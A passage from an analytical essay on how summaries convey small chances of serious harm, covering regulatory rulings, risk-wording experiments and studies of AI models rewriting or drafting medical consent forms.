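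The other reason was climate change, which the groups said would bring more frequent storms and worse floods. The Commission answered that earthquakes and fires generally contribute far more to a plant's risk than wind and water do, and that existing rules already require plants to withstand natural hazards. It also promised to revisit the generic EIS every ten years.

Both answers rested on a large margin. In 1996 the Commission had deliberately estimated the risk on the high side and still called it small. Its new estimates were on average about 120 times lower, and the factors it expected to raise the risk did so only four- or fivefold.

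The court denied the petition on 21 July 2026. It noted that in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court had told judges to defer to agencies' reasonable choices about how deeply to analyse an issue. It distinguished the 2012 case because this time the Commission had studied the accidents themselves and used its safety rules only to support that study. The court added that nobody had offered an estimate that would meaningfully reduce the margin. People with evidence about a particular plant can still ask the Commission to waive the generic finding.

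On the arguments before it, the court's conclusion is hard to fault. Ageing and storms would have to multiply the estimated risk more than a hundredfold to overturn the rating. But that margin applies to harm multiplied by probability, and such an average can mislead, as it did in the invented town. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a severe accident would cost $100 billion and that each reactor has a 1-in-100,000 chance of one each year. The expected cost is $1 million per reactor per year, the same as for a plant that is certain to cause $1 million of damage every year. The United States had 94 working reactors at the end of 2024. If all of them ran for another 20 years, the chance of at least one such accident would be about 1.9%. A national regulator might reasonably accept that. A family living beside one of the plants faces a much smaller chance, but would also want to know that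 they could lose their home in an accident.

Because the groups did not contest the weighting, the court never considered whether "small" is a fair word to use with the public. A summary stating that severe accidents have a small environmental impact would be faithful to the source, but a lay reader could easily take it to mean that a meltdown would be a minor event. A summary that copies the source's wording can also repeat its errors. The Commission described the 120-fold fall in its estimates as a "decrease of more than 10,000 percent", although nothing can decrease by more than 100%. The correct figure is about 99.2%.

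### Consent forms and investment products

Other laws regulate the short version directly. Since January 2019, the revised Common Rule for American research has required consent forms to open with "key information", a concise account of what is most likely to help someone understand why they might or might not want to take part. When the government published the rule in 2017, it suggested five topics for this opening, including the reasonably foreseeable risks. As with environmental law, which uses almost the same phrase, the rule does not tell researchers which risks to include or require them to give odds.

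The government used a cancer trial as its example and suggested that the summary give the most important risks, much as a doctor would tell a patient how sick chemotherapy will make them. This advice is useful, but sickness from chemotherapy is common, so a researcher who followed the example closely could list nausea in the summary and leave a rare fatal reaction for a later page. The rule's general test favors including the fatal reaction, since a small chance of death is an obvious reason not to join a trial.

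There is little evidence that the opening section informs people about severe risks. The imaginary-trial experiment described in the previous section tested versions of this opening, but its findings on willingness to enrol cannot show whether readers knew what might go wrong. People might enrol at the same rate because they understood the risk and accepted it, or because they never noticed it.

European financial law is far more specific. Since 2018, anyone who sells a packaged investment product to ordinary investors in the European Union has had to provide a key information document of no more than three A4 pages. It must show what an investor might get back in favourable, moderate, unfavourable and stress scenarios, the last of which assumes extreme market conditions. Sellers cannot omit the stress scenario on the grounds that it is unlikely, and they cannot make it milder, because the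 law prescribes the calculation.

This solves a problem that troubled CEQ for years, which was how to decide which of many bad outcomes to call the worst case. The document does so by giving only the size of the loss under stress and omitting its probability, which the 1978 environmental rule required. An investor who sees that €10,000 could shrink to €2,000 does not learn whether that happens once in ten years or once in a thousand.

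A fixed formula can also mislead every reader of a summary. In January 2018, within weeks of the documents' introduction, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority warned that the performance scenarios for a minority of products might look too optimistic and could mislead consumers. The original formulas relied on returns from recent years, which had been good. Britain later replaced the scenarios in its own version with a written description of what could affect performance, while the European Union kept them and revised the calculations. An investor who understood an optimistic table perfectly would still have been misled, so testing readers' comprehension is not enough to show that a summary is accurate.

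### The case against worst cases

The strongest objections to worst-case disclosure come from the dispute that led to the 1986 change. Masterman lists the complaints that CEQ collected: one can always imagine a worse case, experts in risk analysis did not support the method, and agencies could not apply it usefully. Critics also argued that fanciful scenarios do little to help officials balance real interests, and that writing them diverts money from better studies. Masterman adds that requiring worst cases could weaken environmental protection, because officials could justifiably give little weight to guesswork.

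Aagaard, writing 23 years later, argues that a duty to describe the worst case leads to political fights over which case is the worst, because agencies tend to play down unlikely risks and a project's opponents tend to concentrate on them. Aagaard adds that almost every environmental decision involves uncertainty, and an agency could not describe a worst case for all of it.

When CEQ first proposed its rule, some commenters feared that readers would give too much weight to remote possibilities. CEQ replied that the agency also had to indicate how likely the worst case was. That is a good reply if readers can use a small probability, which experiments can test.

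Interest in worst cases revived after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010 and the Fukushima meltdowns in 2011, both of which involved risks previously dismissed as improbable. Several legal scholars called for the 1978 rule to return. Two disasters are weak evidence for restoring it, since nobody counts the many worst cases that never happened. Daniel Cole, one of the scholars whom Aagaard quotes, argued more convincingly that an environmental impact statement is more likely to lead to additional safety measures if it contains a worst case. If that is right, describing the worst case is worthwhile whenever the precaution is cheap, even if the disaster never comes. Researchers could test Cole's claim by comparing impact statements from 1978 to 1986 with later ones for similar projects.

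Aagaard proposes judging each risk by its probability, severity and uncertainty together, and requiring agencies to explain how it affects their decision. This comes close to the standard of decision-relevant completeness. Its weakness, which Aagaard acknowledges, is that the agency making the judgement usually wants the project. Aagaard relies on courts to enforce careful procedure, but they have had less room to do so since *Seven County*.

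Most of these objections are about producing a worst case, and they are much weaker when the summariser only has to report one that already exists. The engineers who wrote the invented town's report had already estimated the chance of the worst outcome and its cost, so repeating their estimate requires no speculation or new research. The sentence that would have changed the vote is 18 words long. Choosing a worst case is also easier, because the summariser can use the most severe outcome to which the source assigns a probability.

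Summarizing is harder when the source describes a severe outcome without giving its probability. Leaving the outcome out in effect treats its probability as zero, and inventing a figure would misrepresent the source. The summary can describe the outcome and state that nobody has estimated its probability. Even under the template, an agency has to disclose such a gap, and a summary that drops the disclosure makes the project look better understood than it is.

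## How should a small chance of serious harm be worded?

Even when the source gives a probability for the invented town's worst case, a summary could word it as "a 1% chance", "1 in 100", "10 in 1,000" or "unlikely". All four are true, but experiments show that readers interpret them differently. Nearly all of these experiments are about medicine, and many test ordinary side effects, so they are only an indirect guide to how people understand the chance of a catastrophe.

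### Words such as "rare"

European drug regulators define the frequency words in medicine leaflets numerically. A "common" side effect occurs in 1 to 10% of the people who take a drug, and a "rare" one in 0.01 to 0.1%. Few readers know these definitions. Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, reviewed studies of what people think such words mean. The table compares the averages from that review with the regulators' definitions, as compiled by Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025) in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*.

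| Word | Regulators' meaning | People's average reading |
|---|---|---|
| Very common | 10% or more | 60% |
| Common | 1 to 10% | 59% |
| Uncommon | 0.1 to 1% | 18% |
| Rare | 0.01 to 0.1% | 10% |

The average reading of "rare" is 100 times the highest figure the regulators allow for the word. Averages exaggerate the problem a little, because nobody can guess below zero and a few very high guesses pull the mean up. But readers given numbers come much closer, even though they can't guess below zero either. In *Words or numbers?*, a meta-analysis of ten studies, people given words put the chance of a common side effect about 35 percentage points higher than people given numbers did, and the chance of a rare one 10 points higher. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment with 120 patients taking statins, in which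 the average estimate was 18.0% for "rare" and 2.1% for the equivalent number.

Numbers reduced readers' errors but did not eliminate them. An estimate of 2.1% is more than 20 times the top of the "rare" band, and in the meta-analysis, 9–50% of people who received a number gave the correct probability afterwards.

People are just as imprecise when turning numbers into words. In *Risk communication in clinical trials*, participants saw frequencies and were asked to pick the word regulators use for each. For a chance of 1 in 200, 45% chose "common" and only 29% chose the correct word, "uncommon". People therefore use "common" for a risk of 0.5%, but take it to mean about 59% when they see it without a number. Interpretations also vary from person to person. In a 1982 survey used in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), a study of how AI models use such words, the middle half of estimates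 for "likely" ranged from 55% to 85%.

If the town's summary called the catastrophe "unlikely", a councillor might take that to mean an 18% chance, which is the average reading of the word. The expected damage from the worst case would then seem to be about $265 million instead of $15 million, and the councillor would vote no. That happens to be the right vote, but the councillor would also vote no if the true chance were one in a thousand and the project well worth having. Another councillor might take "unlikely" to mean "not worth worrying about". When a summary replaces a number with an adjective, readers have to guess the probability, and their votes may depend on the guess.

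Leaving out the probability can also increase alarm. In *Presenting decision-relevant numerical information to Dutch women aged 50–70*, women who learned about hormone treatment for breast cancer without any probabilities rated its risk at 7.34, against 6.44 for women who saw the probabilities in a picture. For chemotherapy there was no clear difference between any two formats, and the format did not affect what the women said they would choose.

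### "1 in 200", "5 in 1,000" or 0.5%

The same risk can seem larger or smaller depending on how it is written. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* showed people the same risks in different formats and measured how large the risks seemed. Compared with a percentage, "x in 100" raised the perceived risk by 11 points, "x in 1,000" by 13 and "1 in x" by 30. The smallest risk in that experiment was 0.1%, and the differences between formats may shrink for smaller risks.

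Perhaps "1 in 200" is the most alarming wording because readers picture themselves as the one. The usual explanation, that people attend to the first number and neglect the second, would account for 5 in 1,000 looking bigger than 0.5%, but it can't account for the effect of "1 in 200", where the first number is only 1. In their large systematic review, *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025) also conclude that the "1 in x" format changes how people perceive and feel about a probability. They found much weaker evidence that formats change what people do.

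Another problem with the "1 in x" format is that larger numbers mean smaller risks. A patient comparing a 1-in-200 chance of infection with a 1-in-50 chance of bleeding has to notice that bleeding is more likely, even though 50 is the smaller number. It is much easier to compare the risks with a shared denominator, as 5 in 1,000 and 20 in 1,000.

Researchers disagree about whether percentages or frequencies are better. *The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) describes a trial with 2,944 people, which found that percentages alone worked at least as well as percentages and frequencies together, and that people understood percentages better than frequencies alone. Two smaller web experiments, with 148 and 137 people, suggested that some readers understand frequencies more accurately. The larger trial deserves more weight, but frequencies avoid decimals when the chance is below 1%.

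Some readers mistake the "1,000" in "out of 1,000" for the number of people studied. In *Risk communication in tables versus text*, Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020) gave 2,305 British adults figures "out of 100" or "out of 1,000" people. Of the 1,519 who left comments, 7.9% made this mistake and complained that the sample was too small, although the figures came from reviews that covered many more patients. Writing "of every 1,000 people who have this operation" should make the mistake less likely, though Brick and colleagues did not test that wording.

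### Relative and absolute risk

Changes in risk offer more room to mislead. An advertisement for Lipitor, a drug that lowers cholesterol, claimed that it "cuts the risk of stroke by nearly half". In the trial behind the claim, 2.8% of people without the drug had a stroke over four years, compared with 1.5% of those taking it. The same result has two forms:

- Relative: (2.8 − 1.5) ÷ 2.8 = 46% fewer strokes.
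- Absolute: 2.8 − 1.5 = 1.3 percentage points, or 13 fewer strokes for every 1,000 people over four years.

Only the absolute risks of stroke, 2.8% without Lipitor and 1.5% with it, show a patient how much the drug is likely to help. The relative reduction would be the same if the drug cut strokes from 2.8 in a million to 1.5 in a million. Schwartz and Woloshin use this example to criticise the advertisement, but they accidentally swap the two figures, giving 2.8% for people on Lipitor and 1.5% for people not taking it. An AI summary that repeated their sentence would mislead patients into thinking that the drug nearly doubles the risk of stroke.

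Mixing relative and absolute figures in one summary is worse than using either alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the drug also raises the chance of a fatal reaction from 1 to 5 in 100,000. One accurate summary would be that the drug cuts the risk of stroke by nearly half and adds 0.004 percentage points to the risk of a fatal reaction. Another would be that it cuts the risk of stroke by 1.3 percentage points and makes a fatal reaction five times as likely. The same reader would want the drug after reading the first summary but fear it after reading the second.

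Experiments confirm that people judge a treatment more favorably when its benefit is stated in relative rather than absolute terms. *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* (Farmer, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. Malenka and colleagues (1993) found that 57% of patients would choose a medicine when they saw its relative benefit, and 15% when they saw its absolute benefit. Perneger and Agoritsas (2011) found that 90% of patients judged a new drug effective when shown the relative reduction in deaths, and 67% when shown the absolute reduction. Doctors answered similarly, at 94% and 68%. Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in their review of more than 100 studies, *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*.

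Farmer and colleagues ran an experiment on the BBC News website in March 2019, using a real story about mushrooms and mild memory problems. Some visitors read that eating mushrooms lowered the chance of a diagnosis by 50%, and others read that it fell from 19 to 9 in 100. At the end of the story, 1,093 people followed a link and completed a survey. Readers of the relative version had to guess the absolute risks, and 97% of them were wrong, typically by 11 points on the higher figure, although their median guesses of 17 and 9 were nearly right. The typical reader of the absolute version remembered both figures exactly. Of the 189 people who guessed, 30 put the risk higher for those who ate more mushrooms.

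Readers rated the absolute version just as interesting and as easy to understand, which removes the main reason for leaving the number out. This is more useful to summary writers than the unsurprising finding that remembering a number is easier than guessing it. Survey respondents were older and better educated than the public, and about 80% had a degree.

Absolute figures are not always enough to convey a small chance of serious harm. Farmer and colleagues note that relative risk may suit a severe but unlikely outcome with an easy precaution, such as wearing a seat belt. A resident who reads that a project raises the yearly chance of a dam failure from 1 to 5 in 100,000 may dismiss both numbers, but would learn from "five times as likely" that the project is now the main source of danger. The safest course is to give both absolute risks and the ratio.

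### Survival, death and ranges

A summary can say that 99 in 100 patients survive an operation or that 1 in 100 die. People are more likely to choose a treatment when they read the survival rate, and one explanation is that they take the wording as a hint. A doctor who mentions deaths seems to be advising against the operation. An AI model that writes "99% of patients survive" may therefore seem to recommend the operation, even if nobody asked for a recommendation.

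The effect reverses when the number describes a benefit. In Perneger and Agoritsas's experiment, 68% of doctors called a drug effective when they read that it reduced deaths by two percentage points, compared with 52% when they read that it increased survival by the same amount. Mentioning deaths instead of survival makes both risks and benefits seem larger. The obvious remedy is to give both figures ("of every 100 patients, 99 survive and 1 dies"), which adds only a few words.

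Uncertainty about the probability is harder to convey. Suppose the town's engineers put the chance of the worst case at 1%, but think it could be anywhere from 0.1% to 3%. With the other figures unchanged, the project breaks even at about 0.55%. At the bottom of the range the town gains $6.7 million on average, and at the top it loses $36.8 million. If the councillors have to vote today and care only about averages, they need only the best estimate of 1%. But they need the range to see that a further study could reverse the answer, which is a reason to postpone the vote.

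There is little experimental evidence on whether lay readers can use such a range. The 2026 review of medicine leaflets describes an experiment with 134 people in which exact frequencies led to better estimates than bands for two of four side effects of tamoxifen, a breast cancer drug. However, those bands were fixed categories and did not express doubt about the figure. Brick and colleagues avoided the question by replacing several ranges in their material with single figures.

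### The drug facts box and decision aids

Schwartz and Woloshin put these lessons into practice in the drug facts box, a one-page table that gives the chance of each benefit and side effect with and without the drug. They and their colleague Gilbert Welch tested it in two American randomised trials, which Wiencke describes in *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"*. In the first, 231 people saw advertisements for two heartburn drugs with either the boxes or the standard small print. In the box group, 70% recognised that one drug was a lot more effective, compared with 8% of the control group. When asked to choose a drug, 68% of the box group and 31% of the control group picked the better one.

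The second trial was about drugs that prevent heart disease. Of the people with the box, 72% correctly identified how much one of the drugs reduced the risk of a heart attack, compared with 9% of those without it. Of the people without the box, 65% overestimated the benefit at least tenfold.

Neither trial shows that a table is better than prose, because the standard small print used for comparison gave no figures for the benefits. Brick and colleagues tested the layout itself by presenting identical facts in a box and in paragraphs. Half of their participants read about antibiotics for ear infections and half about flu vaccines. The box group answered 79.6% of the comprehension questions correctly and the text group 69.7%, and the advantage held at every level of education. Much of the table's advantage in the American trials probably came from the numbers themselves, but the layout helps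 too.

A facts box can still describe a small chance of serious harm poorly. Schwartz and Woloshin's example, for Abilify added to antidepressants, gives percentages for severe restlessness (an extra 21% of patients) and clinically important improvement (an extra 11%), but it describes the life-threatening side effects as "uncommon", with no figure. A facts box can include figures for serious harms. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* reproduces one for the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab that quantifies brain swelling and bleeding.

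Patient decision aids go further than a facts box by setting out the options, giving the benefits and harms of each, and helping patients work out what matters to them. The latest Cochrane review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), pooled 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants. Compared with usual care, decision aids raised knowledge by about 12 points out of 100. Across 25 of the trials, patients who used them were also 1.94 times as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks. The absolute gain depends on how many patients would have been accurate without the aid. If 20% would have been, the aid raises the share to about 39%, and if 40% would have been, to about 78%.

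The review found no difference in decision regret, meaning how sorry patients felt about their choice afterwards. This differs from regret as the value lost by acting on a summary. Felt regret is a poor test of a summary because patients who never learn what a better-informed choice would have been may feel none. The review's finding that decision aids probably bring choices closer to patients' informed values is more relevant, though the evidence is only moderately certain.

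### Exact numbers or the gist

Schwartz and Woloshin think that patients need a number for every important outcome. In an early study, 97% of 203 people correctly read percentages from their table. But fuzzy-trace theory, developed by the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd, suggests that adults decide mostly from the basic meaning of a message, or its gist. Readers also store the exact wording and figures, but that memory fades quickly. The gist is often as crude as "some risk of dying" against "no risk of dying". According to this theory, a reader can recite "1%" without understanding what it means.

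In Brick and colleagues' follow-up survey about six weeks later, participants had forgotten nearly all the figures but remembered some of the meaning, which fits the theory. On the four questions that asked for an exact number, those who had seen the box averaged 0.10 correct answers, and those who had read the text averaged 0.12. On the eight multiple-choice questions, the averages were 3.48 and 3.20, compared with 1.6 expected from guessing.

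The box also improved comprehension by ten points without changing decisions. In the first survey, 63% of the box group and 61% of the text group would have recommended the treatment to a relative. A gist theorist could say the extra precision was wasted because both groups had drawn the same gist. A defender of numbers could reply that neither treatment was clearly right, so people who understood the figures better had no reason to favour one. In the heartburn trial, where one drug was clearly better, figures did change people's choices. They did so by changing the judgement that one drug was "a lot more effective", which is itself a gist. Numbers and gist are therefore less opposed than the debate suggests, and the practical disagreement is over whether the reader or the writer should turn the numbers into a gist.

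The choice of wording matters in a 150-word summary because space is limited. "Over four years, 28 of every 1,000 people had a stroke without the drug and 15 with it" takes 18 words. The facts box for tamoxifen has nine rows, which would take about 162 words at that length. A writer who insists on exact numbers for every outcome must therefore use a table or drop some outcomes, and a severe but rare one is easily dropped because its number looks so small.

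A summary written for gist would explain what the numbers mean: "The project would probably make money, but there is a small chance that it would bankrupt the town." Readers would remember this, but the sentence would be the same whether the chance was 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, and a sensible town might refuse the project at 1 in 100 and accept it at 1 in 10,000. It also lets the writer judge whether the chance is small. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's "small" rating for severe accidents shows how badly a writer's gist can serve a reader.

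For the worst outcome, the summary should give both the figures and what they would mean for the town: "There is a 1% chance of $1.5 billion in damage, which is more than seven times the town's budget and would bankrupt it." That is only five words longer than the sentence the first summary left out. The writer must know the town's budget, which the technical report may not contain. To make room, the summary can describe minor and reversible effects without figures, because an error about them does the reader little harm.

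### How AI models put risks into words

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 test how AI models word risks, and most of them cover only part of the task. In March 2025, Jackson and colleagues tested how models interpret risk words by putting simulated patients' questions about terms such as "rare" to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have since replaced all four. When required to give a number, the models put "rare" at 4.2% on average and "common" at 36%, which is closer to the public's readings than to the regulators' definitions. So a model that gives a patient a number for the "rare" in a leaflet could overstate the risk at least fortyfold.

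Without that requirement, the models often gave no number. ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 withheld one in about 93% of answers, Grok 2.0 in 76% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 31%. Claude's share rose to 39% when the condition was severe and 43% when the patient sounded anxious. Caution is defensible when the question gives only a word for the risk and no source, but it made Claude less likely to give a figure to patients facing the worst outcomes.

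*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites earlier research in which models converted probability words into numbers much as people do, but the models' prior beliefs about the claim distorted the result much more than people's did. If an engineer calls a dam failure "possible," a model with a prior belief that dams are safe might assign it a lower probability than the engineer meant.

The reverse task, choosing words for numbers, is closer to summarising. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models sets of probability estimates for events such as floods, cancer and severe allergic reactions. The models picked one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the estimate was. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood, where 1 means that stronger words always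 go with higher numbers and the model uses the full range of words. It also chose the same phrase whenever it was given the same input. None of the other eight models, most of which were small, scored above 0.78.

GPT-5.4 scored 0.37 on certainty, and no model exceeded 0.40. A different way of measuring uncertainty raised GPT-5.4's score to 0.57, still far below its score for likelihood. All the models defaulted to middling phrases such as "somewhat certain", whatever the data showed. They did no better when given the exact figures, with no statistics to work out, which suggests that the difficulty lies in the wording. A summary written this way could describe a well-studied risk and a rough guess in the same terms, and the town's councillors would not learn that the engineers were unsure.

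GPT-5.4's good result on likelihood is weak evidence of how well it words small chances of serious harm. The lowest probability in the experiment was 5%, five times the chance of the town's catastrophe and a hundred times that of a 1-in-2,000 surgical death. The researchers also required the models to choose a phrase from a list, so the experiment did not test whether the models would have kept the number.

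In *Evaluating evidence-based health information from generative AI* (Rebitschek, Carella and colleagues, 2025), the models wrote freely. In October 2024, 300 British adults asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Mistral Large about screening for breast or prostate cancer. Raters used two scales to score the answers on criteria such as whether they gave numbers for benefits and harms and said which group of people each number described. When people had no guidance, the answers earned 17% of the possible points on one scale and 13% on the other. The answers improved moderately when people were advised to ask about options, advantages, risks and how likely each was.

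Those scores partly reflect the questions, which had a median length of seven words and were often too broad to call for figures. In a separate test with precise questions written by the researchers, ChatGPT and Gemini still earned less than half of the points. The models were weak even by 2024 standards, and they were answering from memory, whereas a summariser is given the figures and only has to keep them.

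None of these experiments gave a model a document containing a risk such as 5 in 1,000 and checked how the summary reported it. They therefore cannot show how often current models keep the denominator, replace the figure with "rare", or report a benefit in relative terms and a harm in absolute ones. A researcher could easily test this by listing every probability in a set of consent forms and looking for each one in the models' summaries.

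## Do AI rewrites of consent forms keep the risks?

The Korean study of liver-surgery forms comes closest to that test, but it relied on specialists' judgement and did not trace individual figures. Oh and colleagues told ChatGPT-4o to simplify the seven hospitals' forms for 12-year-olds while keeping all essential information. The rewrites had a quarter fewer words, and their average sentence length fell from about 15 words to nine. Seven liver-surgery specialists scored the originals and the rewrites without knowing which was which, and at least two specialists scored each form. The scale was adapted from an American study that gave 3 points for complete information, 2 for incomplete, 1 for absent and 0 for incorrect.

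| Topic | Original | Rewrite | Change | P (adjusted) | P (simple test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | 2.29 | 1.92 | −0.371 | .01 | .06 |
| Benefits | 2.14 | 2.07 | −0.071 | .76 | .81 |
| Alternatives | 2.14 | 1.93 | −0.214 | .39 | .52 |
| Overall impression | 2.21 | 1.71 | −0.500 | .03 | .13 |

A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the rewriting had no effect. The adjusted figures account for differences in how well hospitals write forms and how harshly specialists mark them. After this adjustment, the risk sections got worse and the benefit sections hardly changed.

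In the form whose risk score fell most, Oh and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4o had generally kept the list of complications but often dropped details about them, such as how severe they could be, which conditions made them likely, what they could lead to and how doctors would manage them. Liver failure and ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen, both lost such details.

Suppose a consent form states that 5% of patients with cirrhosis develop liver failure after the operation, and that half of those with liver failure die. An AI rewrite might tell the patient, "Your liver may not work well after surgery." This still mentions the risk to the liver, but a patient with cirrhosis no longer learns of a 1-in-40 chance of dying from liver failure.

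### Seven forms and a few raters

The simple test in the table compares the seven hospitals' average scores before and after the rewriting. The risk score fell at six hospitals and rose at one, and the result narrowly misses the usual .05 threshold for significance. The adjusted analysis has more data because it uses the individual ratings, but with so few forms this kind of model tends to overstate certainty. ChatGPT-4o probably did weaken the risk sections, but seven forms are too few to be sure.

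The evidence that the risk and benefit scores changed by different amounts is weaker. A clear fall in one score and an unclear fall in the other do not show that the two falls differ. The average difference between the two changes within each hospital was 0.30 points, with a P value of about .25. At two hospitals, the benefit score fell more than the risk score.

Risk-section scores fell by an average of 0.68 points at the three hospitals whose original forms scored highest, and by 0.14 at the other four. Some of this gap would appear whenever forms are scored twice, because a very high first score is partly luck. ChatGPT-4o may also write to much the same standard whatever it receives, which would hurt a thorough form more than a sketchy one. Shortening alone does not explain the losses. The form whose score fell most, from 2.85 to 1.80, lost only 17% of its words, while the score of a form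 that lost nearly half its words fell by 0.65.

Part of the fall may reflect tone. The specialists did not report explicit omissions, but they found the rewrites oversimplified and less professional. They may also have guessed which texts were rewrites, since a form written for a 12-year-old is easy to recognise. Patients lose nothing when a doctor dislikes simple language, but they can lose out if a change of tone makes a danger sound milder. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of leaflets on four pain medicines, in which those written by GPT-3.5 were less serious and more positive in sentiment than the British Pain Society's.

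### Rewriting a form that names no operation

An earlier test reached the opposite conclusion. In April 2023, Ali, Connolly and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the literacy gap for surgical consents*, had GPT-4 simplify the surgical consent forms of 15 large American medical centres while preserving their content and meaning. The median Flesch-Kincaid grade fell from 13.9 to 8.9, and the median length fell from 651 words to 483, about as large a cut as the Korean one. Three of the paper's physician authors compared each pair and agreed that the content remained comparable in all 15. A malpractice defence lawyer judged that every rewrite met the same legal standard as its original.

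These forms were generic, which explains much of the difference. They did not cover any particular operation, so they had no rate of liver failure for a rewrite to omit. One of the paper's examples keeps the severity in plainer words, changing "respiratory failure" to "losing ability to breathe". The reviewers also answered a less precise question. A doctor deciding whether two texts are comparable can say yes despite noticing that one is slightly less detailed, whereas the Korean specialists could lower a section's score by a point.

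### AI drafts against surgeons' notes

AI models do better in studies that ask them to write a new form, though much depends on the human text they are compared with. For *Large Language Model−Based Chatbot vs Surgeon-Generated Informed Consent Documentation for Common Procedures*, Decker, Trang and colleagues asked ChatGPT-3.5 in May 2023 to explain the risks, benefits and alternatives of six common operations to a patient. They compared each answer with what five surgeons at a San Francisco hospital system had written in real patients' consent forms for the same operation. Reviewers who did not know the source gave ChatGPT an average of 2.2 out of 3 and the surgeons 1.6, and found inaccuracies in three of the surgeons' 30 entries and in none of ChatGPT's six.

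ChatGPT and the surgeons both scored 1.7 on risks, which is between absent and incomplete. Most of ChatGPT's overall advantage came from benefits, where it scored 2.3 and the surgeons 1.4, and alternatives, where it scored 2.7 and the surgeons 1.4. The surgeons' forms were a weak comparison, since some recorded only that the surgeon had discussed the risks with the patient.

The review by Dababneh and colleagues misreports this study. Its results table swaps the two overall scores, so the surgeons appear to have done better, and it describes the difference as not statistically significant.

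Other studies also compared AI-written forms with weak human texts. Dababneh and colleagues report a study of ten oral-surgery procedures in which GPT-4 produced more comprehensive forms than the human author, a first-year resident. *Quality of Conventional versus Artificial Intelligence Oral Surgery Consent Forms* (2026) reports higher quality for AI-written forms than for conventional ones from the web. AI-written documents can receive lower ratings when the human texts are stronger. According to *Large language models in patient education*, a 2024 review, plastic surgeons rated ChatGPT's documents about eyelid surgery below the University of Tokyo Hospital's originals on accuracy and informativeness.

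### Drafts for clinical trials

A clinical trial's protocol, the full plan of the study, gives a model much more information than the name of an operation does. In *Transforming Informed Consent Generation Using Large Language Models*, Shi, Luzuriaga and colleagues (2025) had the Mistral 8x22B model use four protocols to write the key information section that must open an American consent form. Eight of the paper's authors, two per protocol, scored the results against the human-written sections. They used a 0-to-3 scale like Decker's, so readers can compare the risk scores from three studies.

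| Study | What the model worked from | Human text | AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues | The hospital's full form | 2.29 | 1.92 |
| Decker and colleagues | The name of the operation | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Shi and colleagues | The trial's protocol | 2.38 | 2.63 |

The ChatGPT-4o rewrites that disappointed the Korean specialists scored higher on risks than the American surgeons' notes did, though the comparison is rough because different people did the scoring in each study. A hospital whose surgeons write one line about risks might therefore benefit from an AI model that would make a good form worse at another hospital.

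Shi and colleagues conclude that the model improved readability without sacrificing accuracy or completeness, but their evidence on risks is very thin. The averages of 2.63 and 2.38 correspond to five "complete" ratings out of eight for the AI text and three out of eight for the human one. The four studies also seem low-risk. They concerned skin-to-skin care for newborns, the bacteria in the mouths of people with respiratory viruses, Covid tests, and a small digital health trial in lung care. A summary of such a study has little or no serious risk to leave out, so these results don't show how well the model would convey the risks of a new cancer drug.

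*InformGen* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a larger project, found serious problems with accuracy. It assembled protocols and consent forms from 900 clinical trials and built a system for drafting the forms. The system's drafts followed 18 rules drawn from US Food and Drug Administration guidance almost perfectly. Five annotators found that 57 to 82% of what GPT-4o wrote without the system was factually accurate, compared with over 90% of the system's drafts after people corrected them. These scores do not count omissions.

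### The Beijing study

The best evidence that AI texts can cover risks better than doctors' own comes from a Beijing hospital. *Quality, readability, and information fidelity* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a test, completed in June 2026, on the cases of 70 patients who had started one of 14 targeted drugs for rheumatic and immune diseases. These drugs can cause serious infections, so Chinese rules require the doctor to explain the risks and alternatives before treatment. DeepSeek-V4-pro wrote the individual part of each patient's consent form from the case records. Three rheumatologists scored its texts and the treating doctors' texts without knowing the source.

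The AI texts had a median score of 15 for risks, which is apparently the top mark, and the doctors' texts had a median of 11. After adjustment, the AI texts scored 3.21 points higher on risks, and the gaps for benefits and alternatives were almost as large. The median for alternatives was 5 for the AI texts and 1 for the doctors' texts.

Other physicians then checked every clinical statement against the records.

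| Texts containing | AI | Doctors | P (adjusted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An omission | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 14 of 70 (20.0%) | .23 |
| An inaccuracy | 7 of 70 (10.0%) | 5 of 70 (7.1%) | .77 |
| Invented content | 19 of 70 (27.1%) | 0 of 70 | <.01 |

The AI texts had fewer than half as many omissions, but the difference could be chance. Most of the AI's omissions concerned a patient's earlier diagnoses or personal risk factors. This failure differs from the Korean one because DeepSeek-V4-pro had no full consent form to condense. The researchers gave it the patient's records and a list of topics to cover, so its information about each drug's dangers had to come mainly from its training. The drugs were well known, and a model trained on a lot of text about them can fill in a "risks" heading every time, which a busy doctor often does not do.

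The same expert panel wrote the model's instructions and the scoring scale. This favoured the AI to some extent, since the raters were looking for the topics the model had been told to cover. But the doctors' template listed the same topics, and the researchers excluded any doctor's form that left a main section blank, which raised the standard the AI had to beat.

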